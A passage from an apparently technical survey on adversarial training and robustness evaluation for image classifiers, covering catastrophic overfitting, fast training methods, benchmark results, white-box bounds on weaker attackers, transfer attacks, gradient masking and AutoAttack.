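ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε).

With α = 1.25ε, the square root of this is 0.89ε, or about 7/255 for a budget of 8/255. The linear approximation is more accurate over this shorter distance. If the random start helps only for that reason, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 should do equally well, and it did, with 45.4% robust accuracy against 45.6% for the random start. Plain FGSM with the full step reached 36.4%, even though the developers stopped training before the collapse in all three cases. The formula also fits the failure at α = 2ε, where the random start no longer shrinks the perturbation.

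A slightly shorter step helps only if the loss is close to linear over that distance. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, plain FGSM training worked for budgets up to 6/255. The random start extended this to 9/255, but robust accuracy was 0% at 10/255. Free training also collapsed at larger budgets. At 16/255, stopping fast training before the collapse gave 22.2% robust accuracy, compared with 30.7% for 10-step PGD training.

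### Remedies and their cost

The remedy that takes the least computation is early stopping. Wong and colleagues attack one training batch with 5-step PGD after each pass through the data and stop when accuracy on it suddenly drops. This gave 38.9% robust accuracy for FGSM from a zero start, but clean accuracy was only 71.1% because training had ended early.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion instead try to keep the loss close to linear. They measure the cosine of the angle between the input gradient at the original image and the gradient at a random point in the allowed box. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, and it fell steeply during the collapse. Their method, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss to keep the cosine high. With this penalty, FGSM training remained robust at budgets where the random start failed.

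Lowering this penalty means differentiating a gradient with respect to the weights, which takes much more computation than a normal update. In Pan and Yao's tests on CIFAR-10, GradAlign took 2.8 times as long as plain FGSM and about four fifths as long as PGD. On Tiny-ImageNet it took ten hours, two more than PGD, the method it was meant to replace. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that aligning the network's class scores instead of its gradients halves GradAlign's training time and improves the result. Niu, Zhang and colleagues then found they could drop the alignment too and just add noise to the images.

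N-FGSM also relies on noise. It draws the random start from a range wider than the budget and doesn't clip the result. In Pan and Yao's tests, it trained in 1,941 seconds, about the same as plain FGSM. Its success is hard to explain if large perturbations cause the collapse, because noise of up to 2ε followed by a step of ε gives a root-mean-square change per pixel of about 1.5ε, well above that of plain FGSM. N-FGSM may work because the step lands in a different place each time, so the network can't lower its training loss by lowering the loss at one point. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiment doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that PGD training can work without this variety. A one-step attack may still need it.

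### The FastAT Benchmark

Developers of fast methods have used different networks, schedules and attacks, so their published results are hard to compare. Pan and Yao therefore reimplemented more than twenty methods in one program, the FastAT Benchmark. Every method trains an 18-layer network for 100 passes through the data, with the same optimiser and no added images. Pan and Yao ran each method three times and kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy under 10-step PGD on held-out images. They then tested it with stronger attacks, including AutoAttack, but don't state the budget.

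The table gives mean accuracy over the three runs. "Robust" means under AutoAttack.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | Seconds | Tiny-ImageNet robust | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 1,996 | 14.9% | 8,109 |
| Fast | 77.7% | 43.1% | 1,902 | 16.3% | 8,129 |
| Free | 75.2% | 44.3% | 1,979 | 13.5% | 8,293 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8% | 1,941 | 18.8% | 8,163 |
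| GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% | 5,612 | 17.9% | 35,944 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.5% | 48.6% | 1,824 | 18.7% | 10,000 |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% | 2,605 | 19.9% | 11,463 |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 50.1% | 2,937 | 10.2% | 15,309 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.4% | 50.5% | 7,027 | 19.8% | 28,573 |

FGSM-RS-CS is a version of fast training designed to make the loss fall more smoothly. LIET, which Pan and Yao helped develop, removes label information during training. NuAT penalises differences between the model's outputs on slightly altered versions of an image.

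No method was best on every measure. PGD with averaged weights was the most robust on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but among the slowest. FGSM-RS-CS was the fastest on CIFAR-10. LIET's lead on Tiny-ImageNet was smaller than the variation between runs. NuAT came second on CIFAR-10 and last on Tiny-ImageNet.

Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training, but this depends on the version of PGD. They say they averaged the weights for every method, yet they list PGD both with and without averaging. On CIFAR-10, several one-step methods beat PGD without averaging, which scored 44.3%, but none beat PGD with averaging. LIET and NuAT came within half a point of the averaged version and took about 40% as long to train.

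The benchmark partly hides catastrophic overfitting because it keeps the best checkpoint, which can come from before a collapse. This may be why plain FGSM scored 37.3% rather than zero. The instability still shows in the differences between runs. Fast training had a standard deviation of 5.3 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. ELLE, which penalises curvature in the loss, had a mean of 32.5% and a standard deviation of 25.3 points, which would fit two runs near 47% and one near 3%. Under 50-step PGD, ELLE's mean was 47.2%, so choosing checkpoints by PGD accuracy can also favour a network whose gradients make PGD ineffective.

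### SORA

Shortening the step where the loss is curved is another way to avoid overshooting the peak. Earlier methods chose the step size from the gradient's magnitude or by reinforcement learning. SORA (Teymourian et al., ICML 2026) estimates the curvature from gradients that training already computes.

Suppose the loss is quadratic along the attack direction, so its slope changes at a constant rate. Let r be the slope after a trial step divided by the slope at the start. The loss peaks at a distance equal to the trial step's length divided by 1 − r. In the earlier example, the slope goes from 8 to −8 over a full step, so r is −1 and the peak is halfway along the step.

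If the developer extends the backward pass for the weight update to the pixels, as in free training, it also gives the slope at the altered image. This slope comes too late to change the attack on that batch, so SORA keeps a running average of r and uses it for the next batch. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the step size is 0.02/(1 − r), up to a maximum of 2ε. At a budget of 8/255, the step is at its maximum when r is above about 0.68, and shrinks to about 5/255 when r is zero. Each pixel moves by a random fraction of this step from a random start. SORA clips the result to the valid pixel range but not to the budget.

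Teymourian and colleagues also use the same two gradients to warn of collapse. They track PertAlign, the cosine of the angle between the gradients. In one run of FGSM training, PertAlign began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under PGD visibly diverged from accuracy under FGSM.

SORA was compared with other fast methods at 8/255, using AutoAttack. PathMNIST contains medical images, and ImageNet-100 contains 100 of ImageNet's classes. AAER penalises adversarial training examples whose loss is lower than the original image's.

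| Training | PathMNIST clean | PathMNIST robust | ImageNet-100 clean | ImageNet-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 36.5% | 0.4% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 74.9% | 1.9% | 49.4% | 15.5% |
| AAER | 81.4% | 1.9% | 48.3% | 17.2% |
| SORA | 84.9% | 35.5% | 57.3% | 18.6% |

N-FGSM does well on CIFAR-10 but gives almost no robustness on the medical images, so success on the usual benchmark doesn't show that a remedy works in general. The comparison uses the best settings from earlier papers, which might have put the older methods at a disadvantage. Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings but found none that worked well on PathMNIST without a significant loss on other datasets such as CIFAR-10.

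The adaptive step matters mainly on difficult data. On CIFAR-10, SORA used the maximum step for almost all of training, while on PathMNIST it kept adjusting. Removing the adaptive step on PathMNIST lowered accuracy under 10-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%. SORA's AutoAttack score in the table is about ten points below 45.6%, so 10-step PGD considerably overstates its robustness. AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain SORA's results. But SORA's developers ran these tests themselves, and the FastAT Benchmark doesn't include SORA.

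### Training without input gradients

In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (August 2026), Johnson and Rim propose skipping the search entirely and finding sensitive directions from values that a forward pass already computes.

A layer's ReLUs take a vector z and remove its negative part. This is the same as subtracting the component of z along v, the unit vector in the direction of that negative part. For z = (3, −4), v is (0, −1) and the result is (3, 0). Writing every layer this way splits the network's output into two parts, one that depends on which ReLUs are active and one that does not. In a network with L layers of weights, the first part responds to at most L − 1 directions in the input. Multiplying a layer's v by the transposed weights of that layer and all earlier ones gives one of these directions.

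Training then penalises the network's response along these directions, which it recomputes for each image on every forward pass. The calculation resembles a backward pass that ignores the ReLUs, but does not differentiate the loss with respect to the input. Johnson and Rim estimate that the penalty takes about as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps, and report that training with 40 steps took 8.7 times as much computation as training with the penalty.

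To test whether the directions matter, the part of each adversarial perturbation that lay along them was removed. This lowered the attack success rate from 28.0% to 9.2%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 25.4%.

Johnson and Rim tested robustness with AutoAttack, but only on MNIST and at very small budgets. They limited the ℓ2 norm of the change to a fraction of the image's norm. Their method matched 40-step PGD training up to a fraction of 0.012 and 3-step training up to 0.02, but fell behind at larger budgets. A typical MNIST digit has an ℓ2 norm of about 9, so a fraction of 0.02 allows a change of about 0.2. The usual ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 on MNIST allows an ℓ2 change of up to 8.4, more than forty times as much. Johnson and Rim do not claim that the method works for larger images. They attribute its decline at larger budgets to the expansion, which describes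 the network only while roughly the same ReLUs stay active.

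## Why full knowledge of the model bounds every weaker attacker

The methods described so far train and test a network against an attacker who has its weights. Many real attackers don't have the weights but may know the architecture, hold some of the training data or be able to send queries. Even if one of them finds an attack that white-box training never covered, that attack can't do more damage within the perturbation budget than the exact worst case.

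### The proof

Fix the weights θ, an image x and its true class y. A partly informed attacker may train copies of the network, study its answers to queries or simply guess. In the end, this attacker has to submit x + δ for some δ in S, so

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≤ max over δ′ in S of L(θ, x + δ′, y).

The right-hand side depends on the weights, the image and the budget, but not on how the attacker found δ. Averaging both sides over the images shows that the average loss the attacker causes is at most ρ(θ), the min-max objective. The same limit applies to an attacker who picks δ at random, because every possible pick satisfies the inequality. It also applies to an attacker who submits many altered versions of an image and needs only one to work, because the most damaging δ is still in S.

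The same argument applies to the error rate. If an altered image scores 1 when it causes an error and 0 when it doesn't, the maximum score is 1 exactly when some allowed change causes an error. No attacker can therefore push the error rate above the true robust error, so the upper limit of ρ(θ)/ln 2 on the robust error also covers attackers the developer has never thought of.

For small input changes, we can estimate how far a transfer attack falls short of a white-box attack. Let g be the target's input gradient and ĝ the gradient of the attacker's copy. Under an ℓ2 budget of ε, the transfer attacker moves a distance ε along ĝ, which raises the target's loss by about ε‖g‖ cos φ, where φ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with the target's weights would move along g instead and raise the loss by about ε‖g‖. If g = (3, 4) and ε = 0.1, the white-box attack raises the loss by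 about 0.5. The transfer attack raises it by about 0.48 if ĝ = (4, 3), and by about zero if ĝ = (4, −3).

*Transfer-based Adversarial Poisoning Attacks for Online (MIMO-)Deep Receviers* (2024) uses an inequality of this kind to explain attacks on radio receivers that contain neural networks, and notes that the two sides are equal when the copy is the target itself. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), Demontis, Melis and colleagues attribute the success of transfer attacks mainly to the target's vulnerability and the copy's complexity. The target's vulnerability corresponds to ‖g‖ in the formula, and the copy's complexity plausibly matters because it affects the angle.

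### Why extra knowledge never hurts

The proof puts every attacker below the white-box maximum. A second argument puts the weaker attackers in order. Think of a strategy as a rule that turns what the attacker knows into a change δ. A grey-box attacker who also has query access can use any black-box rule by ignoring the additional information, and a white-box attacker can use any grey-box rule in the same way. Someone with the weights doesn't even need query access, because they can compute the answers. The highest average losses that the three can achieve therefore satisfy

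black-box ≤ grey-box ≤ white-box = ρ(θ).

This ordering holds only if each attacker knows everything the next weaker one knows. If one grey-box attacker has the architecture and another has the training data, either might do better, but neither can beat the white-box maximum.

The ordering also applies only to the best attack possible at each level of knowledge. A poor white-box attack can do less damage than a good transfer attack. Vivek and colleagues found that FGSM examples from early training checkpoints fooled an FGSM-trained network more often than FGSM examples computed on the network itself did.

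### What the argument needs

The maximum loss depends on the network's weights and on the whole system around them. If a developer tests one network and then deploys a retrained version, the old network's maximum does not bound the new network's loss. A filter that processes images before they reach the network is also part of the system, so the loss has to be measured on the filter and network together.

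The bound holds only if both attackers have the same perturbation set and budget. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) points out that a model's robustness can vary greatly with the type of attack and the budget. For the linear classifier with w = (2, −1), an attacker who knows both weights can reduce the margin by 0.6 when ε = 0.2, but an attacker who knows only the first weight can reduce it by 0.8 when ε = 0.4. Mądry and colleagues found that their MNIST network, trained at a budget of 0.3, lost accuracy sharply once the budget rose slightly above that.

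The bound also requires the same measure of damage for both attackers. The change that maximises cross-entropy can leave the prediction correct, so a grey-box attacker who looks for errors may cause more of them than a white-box attacker who maximises cross-entropy. Each measure has its own maximum, and the proof applies to each separately.

The bound also assumes that the attacker does not interfere with training. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, describes poisoning as a two-level problem in which the attacker chooses training examples to maximise later errors, and the developer's training produces different weights for each choice. An attacker who plants a hidden trigger this way may never see the final weights, yet can cause errors that the clean network would not have made. The worst case computed for the clean network therefore does not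 bound this attacker. The maximum for the poisoned network would still bound the loss from changes within S, but the trigger may lie outside S.

Finally, the bound holds only if the maximum is exact. Developers usually know only the highest loss that some attack found, and a less informed attacker can exceed that figure without contradicting the proof.

### When the model is secret and random

Some developers choose the model at random to try to hide it from attackers. Suppose the deployed model is w = (2, 1) or w = (2, −1) with equal probability, the label is +1 and ε = 0.2. An attacker who knows which model is in use can cut the margin by 0.6, as with the earlier linear classifier.

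Now suppose the attacker knows the two models but not which one was drawn. Changing the second feature lowers one model's margin by as much as it raises the other's, so it has no effect on average. The average of the two weight vectors is (2, 0), so the attacker can cut the average margin by at most 2 × 0.2 = 0.4.

The two figures come from two different calculations:

max over δ of the average damage = 0.4
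average over models of the maximum damage = 0.6.

The first quantity applies to an attacker who has to choose δ without knowing which model was drawn, and the second to one who learns this before choosing. The first can never exceed the second, because a single δ used against both models can do no better against either model than the best δ for that model.

The average cut in the margin hides a choice that matters to the attacker. Let the input be (0.25, 0), so that both models start with a margin of 0.5:

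| Attacker | Change | Margin under (2, 1) | Margin under (2, −1) | Average cut | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the draw | (−0.2, −0.2) or (−0.2, +0.2) | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 100% |
| Knows the pair, gambles | (−0.2, −0.2) | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 50% |
| Knows the pair, plays safe | (−0.2, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0% |

An attacker who has to fool both models with one change would need a budget just above 0.25, while one who knows which model was drawn needs only about 0.17. The grey-box attacker of Rambau and Richter faces the same difficulty, because it has to fool five copies at once. Each additional network adds a constraint, so the smallest change that fools them all can only stay the same or grow.

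The timing of the draw determines how long the secret protects the developer. If the draw happens once, before deployment, the attacker can submit the gambling change and look at the predicted class. The model is (2, 1) if the prediction is wrong and (2, −1) if it is correct. After this one query, the attacker can do as much damage as one who has the weights.

If the system draws a new model for every input, a query reveals nothing about the next draw. Even an attacker who has stolen every file can't predict it, so the maximum of the average is the right worst case for a single attempt. The average of the maxima is still a valid upper bound, though a pessimistic one. But the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 50% chance of causing an error, five attempts would cause at least one with a probability of about 97%.

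Biggio and Roli counted randomisation among the defences that rely on obscurity. They considered it an open question how far randomisation stops an attacker from training a useful copy of the model.

### Where the argument comes from

Biggio and Roli use full knowledge as the reference point for testing. They divide an attacker's knowledge into four parts: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. An attacker with perfect knowledge (white-box) knows all four, and one with limited knowledge (grey-box) knows only some.

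They also doubt that "zero knowledge" ever literally applies. Someone who attacks an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and, if the classifier sorts animals, that it learned from pictures of animals.

In Biggio and Roli's formulation, the attacker chooses from a set of possible modifications to maximise an objective. The attacker's knowledge of the model affects only the objective, so the same modifications are available whatever the attacker knows. The proof depends on this. Biggio and Roli recommend white-box tests because they provide "empirical upper bounds on the performance degradation" under attack. If the white-box attack used in the test is weak, it can underestimate the degradation, and the resulting bound may be too low.

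In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov described a detector for malicious PDF files that used a nonlinear classifier. The most aggressive evasion they could think of succeeded on only 0.025% of malicious examples, and they guessed that the nonlinearity made the detector robust. Biggio and his co-workers then showed that an attacker could evade nonlinear classifiers by following the gradient, and Šrndić and Laskov later used this attack to break PDF detectors of the same kind. Their original attack was better suited to linear classifiers, so its failure was weak evidence about what a better-informed attacker could do.

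Mądry and colleagues applied the argument to min-max training. They expected a network with a small worst-case loss to be even more robust against transfer attacks, since the attackers in that setting know only things like the rough architecture and the training data.

### What happens on real networks

Mądry and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 network, which had 87.3% accuracy on clean images, using its own gradients and those of two copies, one of which was trained without adversarial examples. Every attack had the same perturbation budget.

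| Attack | Own gradients | Min-max trained copy | Normally trained copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56.1% | 67.0% | 85.6% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% | 64.2% | 86.0% |
| Carlini and Wagner's loss, 30 steps | 46.8% | 78.7% | Not reported |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% | Not reported | Not reported |

The white-box accuracy usually cited, 45.8%, comes from a longer attack than the figures it is compared with, which are 64.2% when the attacker has a min-max trained copy and 86.0% when the copy is normally trained. When every attack uses 7 steps, an attacker with the weights lowers accuracy by 14 points more than one with a min-max trained copy. The normally trained copy is almost useless to the attacker, since it lowers accuracy by only 1.3 points.

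The attack with Carlini and Wagner's loss did more damage than 7-step PGD when it used the network's own gradients and much less when it used the copy's. Its examples may depend more on the particular network. An attacker without the weights therefore can't just choose the attack that works best in white-box tests.

The angle between two networks' input gradients helps explain why transfer attacks fall short. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues compared these gradients in pairs of networks trained from different random starting weights. The gradients were somewhat aligned in normally trained pairs and much less aligned in pairs trained on FGSM examples. Transferred examples also fooled the FGSM-trained networks less often. On CIFAR-10, PGD training likewise reduced transfer.

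More recent networks follow the same pattern. *RobustBlack* (Djilani and Ghamizi, 2024) tested 13 black-box attacks against eight defences on ImageNet. Even the most advanced attacks had limited success against simple adversarially trained models, and networks built to withstand strong white-box attacks such as AutoAttack also resisted black-box attacks better. The success of transfer attacks depended heavily on how closely the copy's robustness matched the target's, which agrees with the gap between the two copies in the table.

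### Smaller gains against decision-based attacks

A low white-box maximum also protects against weaker attackers, but min-max training may improve robustness to them less. Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai (2021), in *Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword*, studied attackers who see only the predicted class. The attacker finds a point on the boundary between two classes, uses queries to estimate which way the boundary faces there, and looks for a small change to the input that crosses it.

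Rahmati and colleagues compared an ordinary ImageNet classifier with an adversarially trained one of the same design. They defined the robustness gain as the ℓ2 norm of the change needed to fool the adversarially trained network divided by the norm needed for the ordinary one. For DeepFool, a white-box attack that repeatedly approximates the classifier as linear, the norms were 3.618 and 0.209, a gain of about 17. On 300 images, the gain was generally lower for three decision-based attacks, and it rose as the attacker made more queries.

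They attribute the lower gain to the shape of the boundary. Adversarial training moves the boundary away from the images but also makes it flatter, so its direction is easier to estimate. The HSJA and GeoDA attacks needed changes of about the same size on the ordinary network. On the trained network, GeoDA, which explicitly assumes a nearly flat boundary, needed much smaller changes than HSJA. DeepFool also benefited, needing a median of 2 iterations on the trained network compared with 4 on the ordinary one.

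Adversarial training can yield a larger gain against a white-box attacker than against a weaker one without violating the bound, because the bound only compares attackers on the same network. Suppose the smallest change that causes an error is 0.2 on the ordinary network and 3.6 on the trained one. A decision-based attacker with few queries might find changes of 10 and 40. The gain is 18-fold against the white-box attacker and 4-fold against the other, but the white-box attacker still needs a much smaller change on both networks.

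In Rahmati and colleagues' measurements, the decision-based attacks also needed larger changes on the trained network than on the ordinary one for the same number of queries, so training still made the attacker's task harder. The relative gain was smaller partly because the attacker's ignorance already gave the ordinary network some protection. That protection weakens as the number of queries grows, which may be why the gain rises.

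### Training only for the attacker one expects

A more serious objection is that the bound can be correct and still lead to a bad decision. Min-max training gives up clean accuracy to resist an attacker who has the weights. If nobody will ever get the weights, the developer has sacrificed that accuracy for protection that isn't needed.

*PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) develops this objection into a defence. Its attacker can download public models for the same task and run known attacks on them, but can't train a model or send many queries. The defence, also called PubDef, computes PGD examples on three or four public models before training starts, then trains the network on clean images and these examples. The altered images don't depend on the network's current weights, so training involves no inner maximisation over δ. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that 50 passes through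 the data take about half as long as with white-box adversarial training.

They tested each network against 264 transfer attacks, made from 24 public models and 11 attack methods, and reported accuracy under the most damaging one:

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 attacked | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 attacked | ImageNet clean | ImageNet attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 0.0% | 81.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
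| White-box adversarial | 85.3% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 32.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 76.2% | 50.8% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef did much better than white-box adversarial training in every column, and it lost almost no clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. It also did well against attacks it had not trained on. Its CIFAR-10 accuracy was 90.3% under the attacks used in training and 88.6% under the worst of all 264 attacks.

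The comparison on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet may be unfair to the older method. The white-box trained networks used there seem to be among the 24 public models used to generate the attacks. If Sitawarin and colleagues didn't exclude them, the attacker had those networks' weights but not PubDef's. The CIFAR-10 comparison doesn't have this problem.

PubDef also depends on guessing what kinds of public models the attacker will use. Sitawarin and colleagues sorted these models into four groups by training method and used one from each. When they left out the group trained to withstand image corruptions such as noise, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 88.6% to 56.9%.

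They also considered a defender who picks one of four networks at random, each trained against a different public model. When both sides chose their best probabilities, the defender's accuracy was 73.0%. A single network trained against all four attacks scored at least 90.4% on each, so in this case broader training helped more than keeping the draw secret.

PubDef's success is compatible with the bound. For any given network, transfer attacks can't cause more errors than the white-box maximum, and white-box PGD reduces PubDef's accuracy to 0%. But the bound doesn't imply that the weights with the lowest white-box error also have the lowest error under transfer attacks. A developer who can directly minimise error under transfer attacks will do at least as well against them as one who minimises white-box error, but may do far worse against a stronger attacker.

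Some stronger attackers don't need the weights. With 1,000 queries, an attack that uses the class scores reduced PubDef's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 8.8%, while the white-box trained network kept 67.3%. Adding random noise as a defence against queries raised accuracy under attack to 79.8% for PubDef and 78.9% for the white-box trained network, but reduced PubDef's clean accuracy to 88.9%. PubDef therefore loses most of its advantage in clean accuracy when the developer also has to defend against queries.

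An attacker with enough money could also collect data and train a private copy of the model. If the model runs on users' own devices, its weights may not stay secret for long. Sitawarin and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which researchers reverse-engineered Google's filter for phishing pages.

A leak of the weights does far more damage to PubDef than to Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. Under 7-step PGD, the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network falls from 64.2% when the attacker uses a copy's gradients to 50.0% when the attacker uses the network's own. PubDef falls from 88.6% to zero. On CIFAR-10, PubDef is 19.8 points more accurate than the network it is compared with if the weights stay secret. If they leak, it falls behind by that network's white-box accuracy, which is at most 67.3% because the query attack already brought it down that far. PubDef therefore classifies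 more attacked images correctly on average if the probability of a leak is below about 23%. This average assumes that the attacker uses only public models until the leak, and it counts a small loss every day the same as total failure on a few days. An operator who can't replace the model quickly after a leak has good reason to give total failure more weight.

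## When a partly informed attacker exceeds the measured worst case

Researchers sometimes find that a transfer attack does more damage to a network than a white-box attack with the same budget. This seems to contradict the white-box bound. But the bound concerns the true maximum loss, and a white-box test yields only the loss that one attack found. For any network, image and budget,

loss found by an attack ≤ true maximum loss ≤ certified bound.

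If a grey-box attack does more damage than the white-box attack used to measure the worst case, the white-box attack must have missed a worse change. A certified bound, by contrast, is a proven upper limit on the damage that any allowed change can do.

For accuracy, the order is reversed. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network provably classifies correctly under every allowed change. It is at most the true robust accuracy, which is at most the accuracy measured under any attack.

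### Networks trained on one-step attacks

Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples with a budget of 8 pixel levels. Its clean accuracy was 90.3%. They then attacked it with its own gradients and with those of independently trained networks of the same architecture:

| Source of the gradients | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD, 7 steps |
|---|---|---|
| The network itself | 95.1% | 0.0% |
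| Copy trained on FGSM examples | 92.2% | 0.0% |
| Copy trained on PGD examples | 72.8% | 71.6% |
| Copy trained normally | 53.7% | 56.5% |

A developer who tested only with white-box FGSM would report 95.1% accuracy, yet an attacker with a normally trained copy and no access to the weights could lower accuracy to 53.7%. The 95.1% figure is suspicious because it is higher than the clean accuracy of 90.3%. An attacker may always leave an image unchanged, so the true robust accuracy can't exceed the clean accuracy. FGSM uses the true label to compute the change, and the network had probably learned to read the label from the resulting pattern, an effect that researchers call label leaking.

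White-box PGD reduces accuracy to 0.0%, so the white-box attack is again at least as strong as any grey-box attack. PGD examples computed on a second FGSM-trained network also reduce the target's accuracy to 0.0%, so against this target, knowing how the developer trained the network is as useful to the attacker as having the weights.

A wide network with ordinary training shows a smaller reversal. Its accuracy under seven-step PGD was 4.1% when the attacker used the network's own gradients and 0.0% when the attacker used gradients from another network with ordinary training. The two figures may come from different training runs, so this gap is weaker evidence than the one in the table.

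Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found the same problem on ImageNet. They studied two large networks, Inception v3 and Inception-ResNet v2, whose developers had trained them against a one-step attack with a budget of 16/256. This attack resembles FGSM but moves the image towards the class that the network considers least likely. The table gives error rates, so higher figures mean a more successful attack:

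| Network | Clean | One step, own gradients | One step, from Inception v4 | Worst of 20 transfer attacks | Random step first, own gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 43.8% | 51.2% | 80.0% |
| Inception v3, one-step trained | 22.0% | 26.6% | 36.3% | 40.8% | 64.8% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, one-step trained | 19.8% | 21.4% | 31.0% | 34.5% | 37.5% |

The white-box attack did more damage than the transfer attacks on the ordinary network, but less on both adversarially trained networks. The transfer results refute the conclusion of an earlier study, which tested the adversarially trained Inception v3 and concluded that its resistance to one-step attacks would extend to attackers without access to the weights.

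Tramèr and colleagues explain that one-step training has two very different kinds of solution. The loss can be low for every allowed change, which is what the developer wants, or only for the changes the one-step attack produces, as in catastrophic overfitting.

The measurements support this explanation. The one-step attack reached about 19% of the highest loss that an iterative attack found on the ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained version. The gradient at the original images was larger after adversarial training, at 0.17 compared with 0.10, so the loss had not become flat there.

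The last column of the table shows that a white-box attacker can easily get around the problem. The attacker first moves each pixel by half the budget in a random direction, then uses the other half for a gradient step. This needs only one gradient, but it raised the error rate of the trained Inception v3 from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps and no random step raised it only to 58.3%, so a random direction was more effective than the network's own gradient for the first half of the budget.

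To fix this, Tramèr and colleagues computed some of the training examples on other, fixed networks, so the network being trained couldn't weaken those examples by distorting its own gradients. With three fixed networks, the worst transfer error of Inception v3 fell from 40.8% to 33.4%, while its clean error rose from 22.0% to 24.2%. White-box attacks with a random step or several steps succeeded about as often as before. The method therefore protects mainly against attackers who lack the weights, as does the later defense PubDef.

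### Attacks from earlier versions of the target

An attacker may also be able to use gradients from an unfinished version of the target. Vivek and colleagues saved an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network after each pass through the training data and computed FGSM examples on every saved version. They tested the finished network on each version's examples and reported its lowest accuracy, which for an FGSM-trained network was 87.1% for perturbations of 2/255, 56.1% for 8/255 and 22.9% for 16/255. The early versions produced the most damaging examples, probably because training had not yet distorted their gradients.

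Few attackers can get a developer's saved versions, but an attacker who knows the training procedure can train a copy and stop early. Developers can use their saved versions as an additional test with little extra work.

Vivek and colleagues also used saved versions of the network for training. Their method stores a copy each time the training loss has fallen by 0.2 and generates some of its FGSM examples from these copies. They report that this raised the lowest accuracy at 8/255 from 56.1% to 79.3%.

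That figure is hard to believe because it is higher than the RobustBench record of 73.7% and the tests used only one-step attacks. On CIFAR-100, the method's lowest accuracy was 65.4% at 8/255 and 67.4% at 16/255. Every change within the smaller budget is also within the larger one, so true robust accuracy can't rise with the budget. The attacks at 16/255 must have missed changes that fool the model and were available at 8/255.

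### Gradient masking and its warning signs

All these cases involve gradient masking, which can arise from training, as in the one-step networks, or from the design of a defence. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied defences of the second kind and developed an attack for each way these defences hide the gradient.

A defence might round every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 0.1 before the image reaches the network. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD can't make progress. Because rounding changes each value only slightly, the attacker can apply it on the forward pass and ignore it on the backward pass. This gives a slightly wrong gradient that is usually good enough to guide the attack over many steps.

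Other defences transform the image at random, so each gradient reflects only one random draw. The attacker then averages gradients over many draws. A third group cleans up the image by processing it repeatedly, which makes the gradient vanish or explode as it is propagated back through the repetitions. The attacker avoids this by rewriting the problem in terms of variables that don't require differentiating through the whole process.

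Athalye and colleagues tried these attacks on nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the attacks defeated six of them completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training. One of these, Mądry and colleagues' min-max training, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 and showed no sign of masking.

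When a transfer attack beats a white-box attack, masking is a likely reason, because the white-box attacker could have submitted the very same images. Athalye and colleagues list four more warning signs, each of which conflicts with what a competent attack would achieve:

- A one-step attack does more damage than a multi-step attack.
- Random sampling within the budget finds errors where a gradient attack finds none.
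- A much larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images.

A network may have masked gradients without showing any of these signs. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise researchers who treat the list as a sufficient test, particularly for defences that inject random noise. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the signs might not cover every case. A sign from the list is good evidence that a measurement is too high, but the absence of signs is much weaker evidence that the measurement is accurate.

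### AutoAttack

A defence is robust only if every possible attack fails, but its developers have little incentive to look for one that succeeds. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore introduced AutoAttack, a package of four attacks with fixed settings, so that testers don't have to tune anything for a new defence. AutoAttack counts an image as misclassified if any of the four attacks succeeds.

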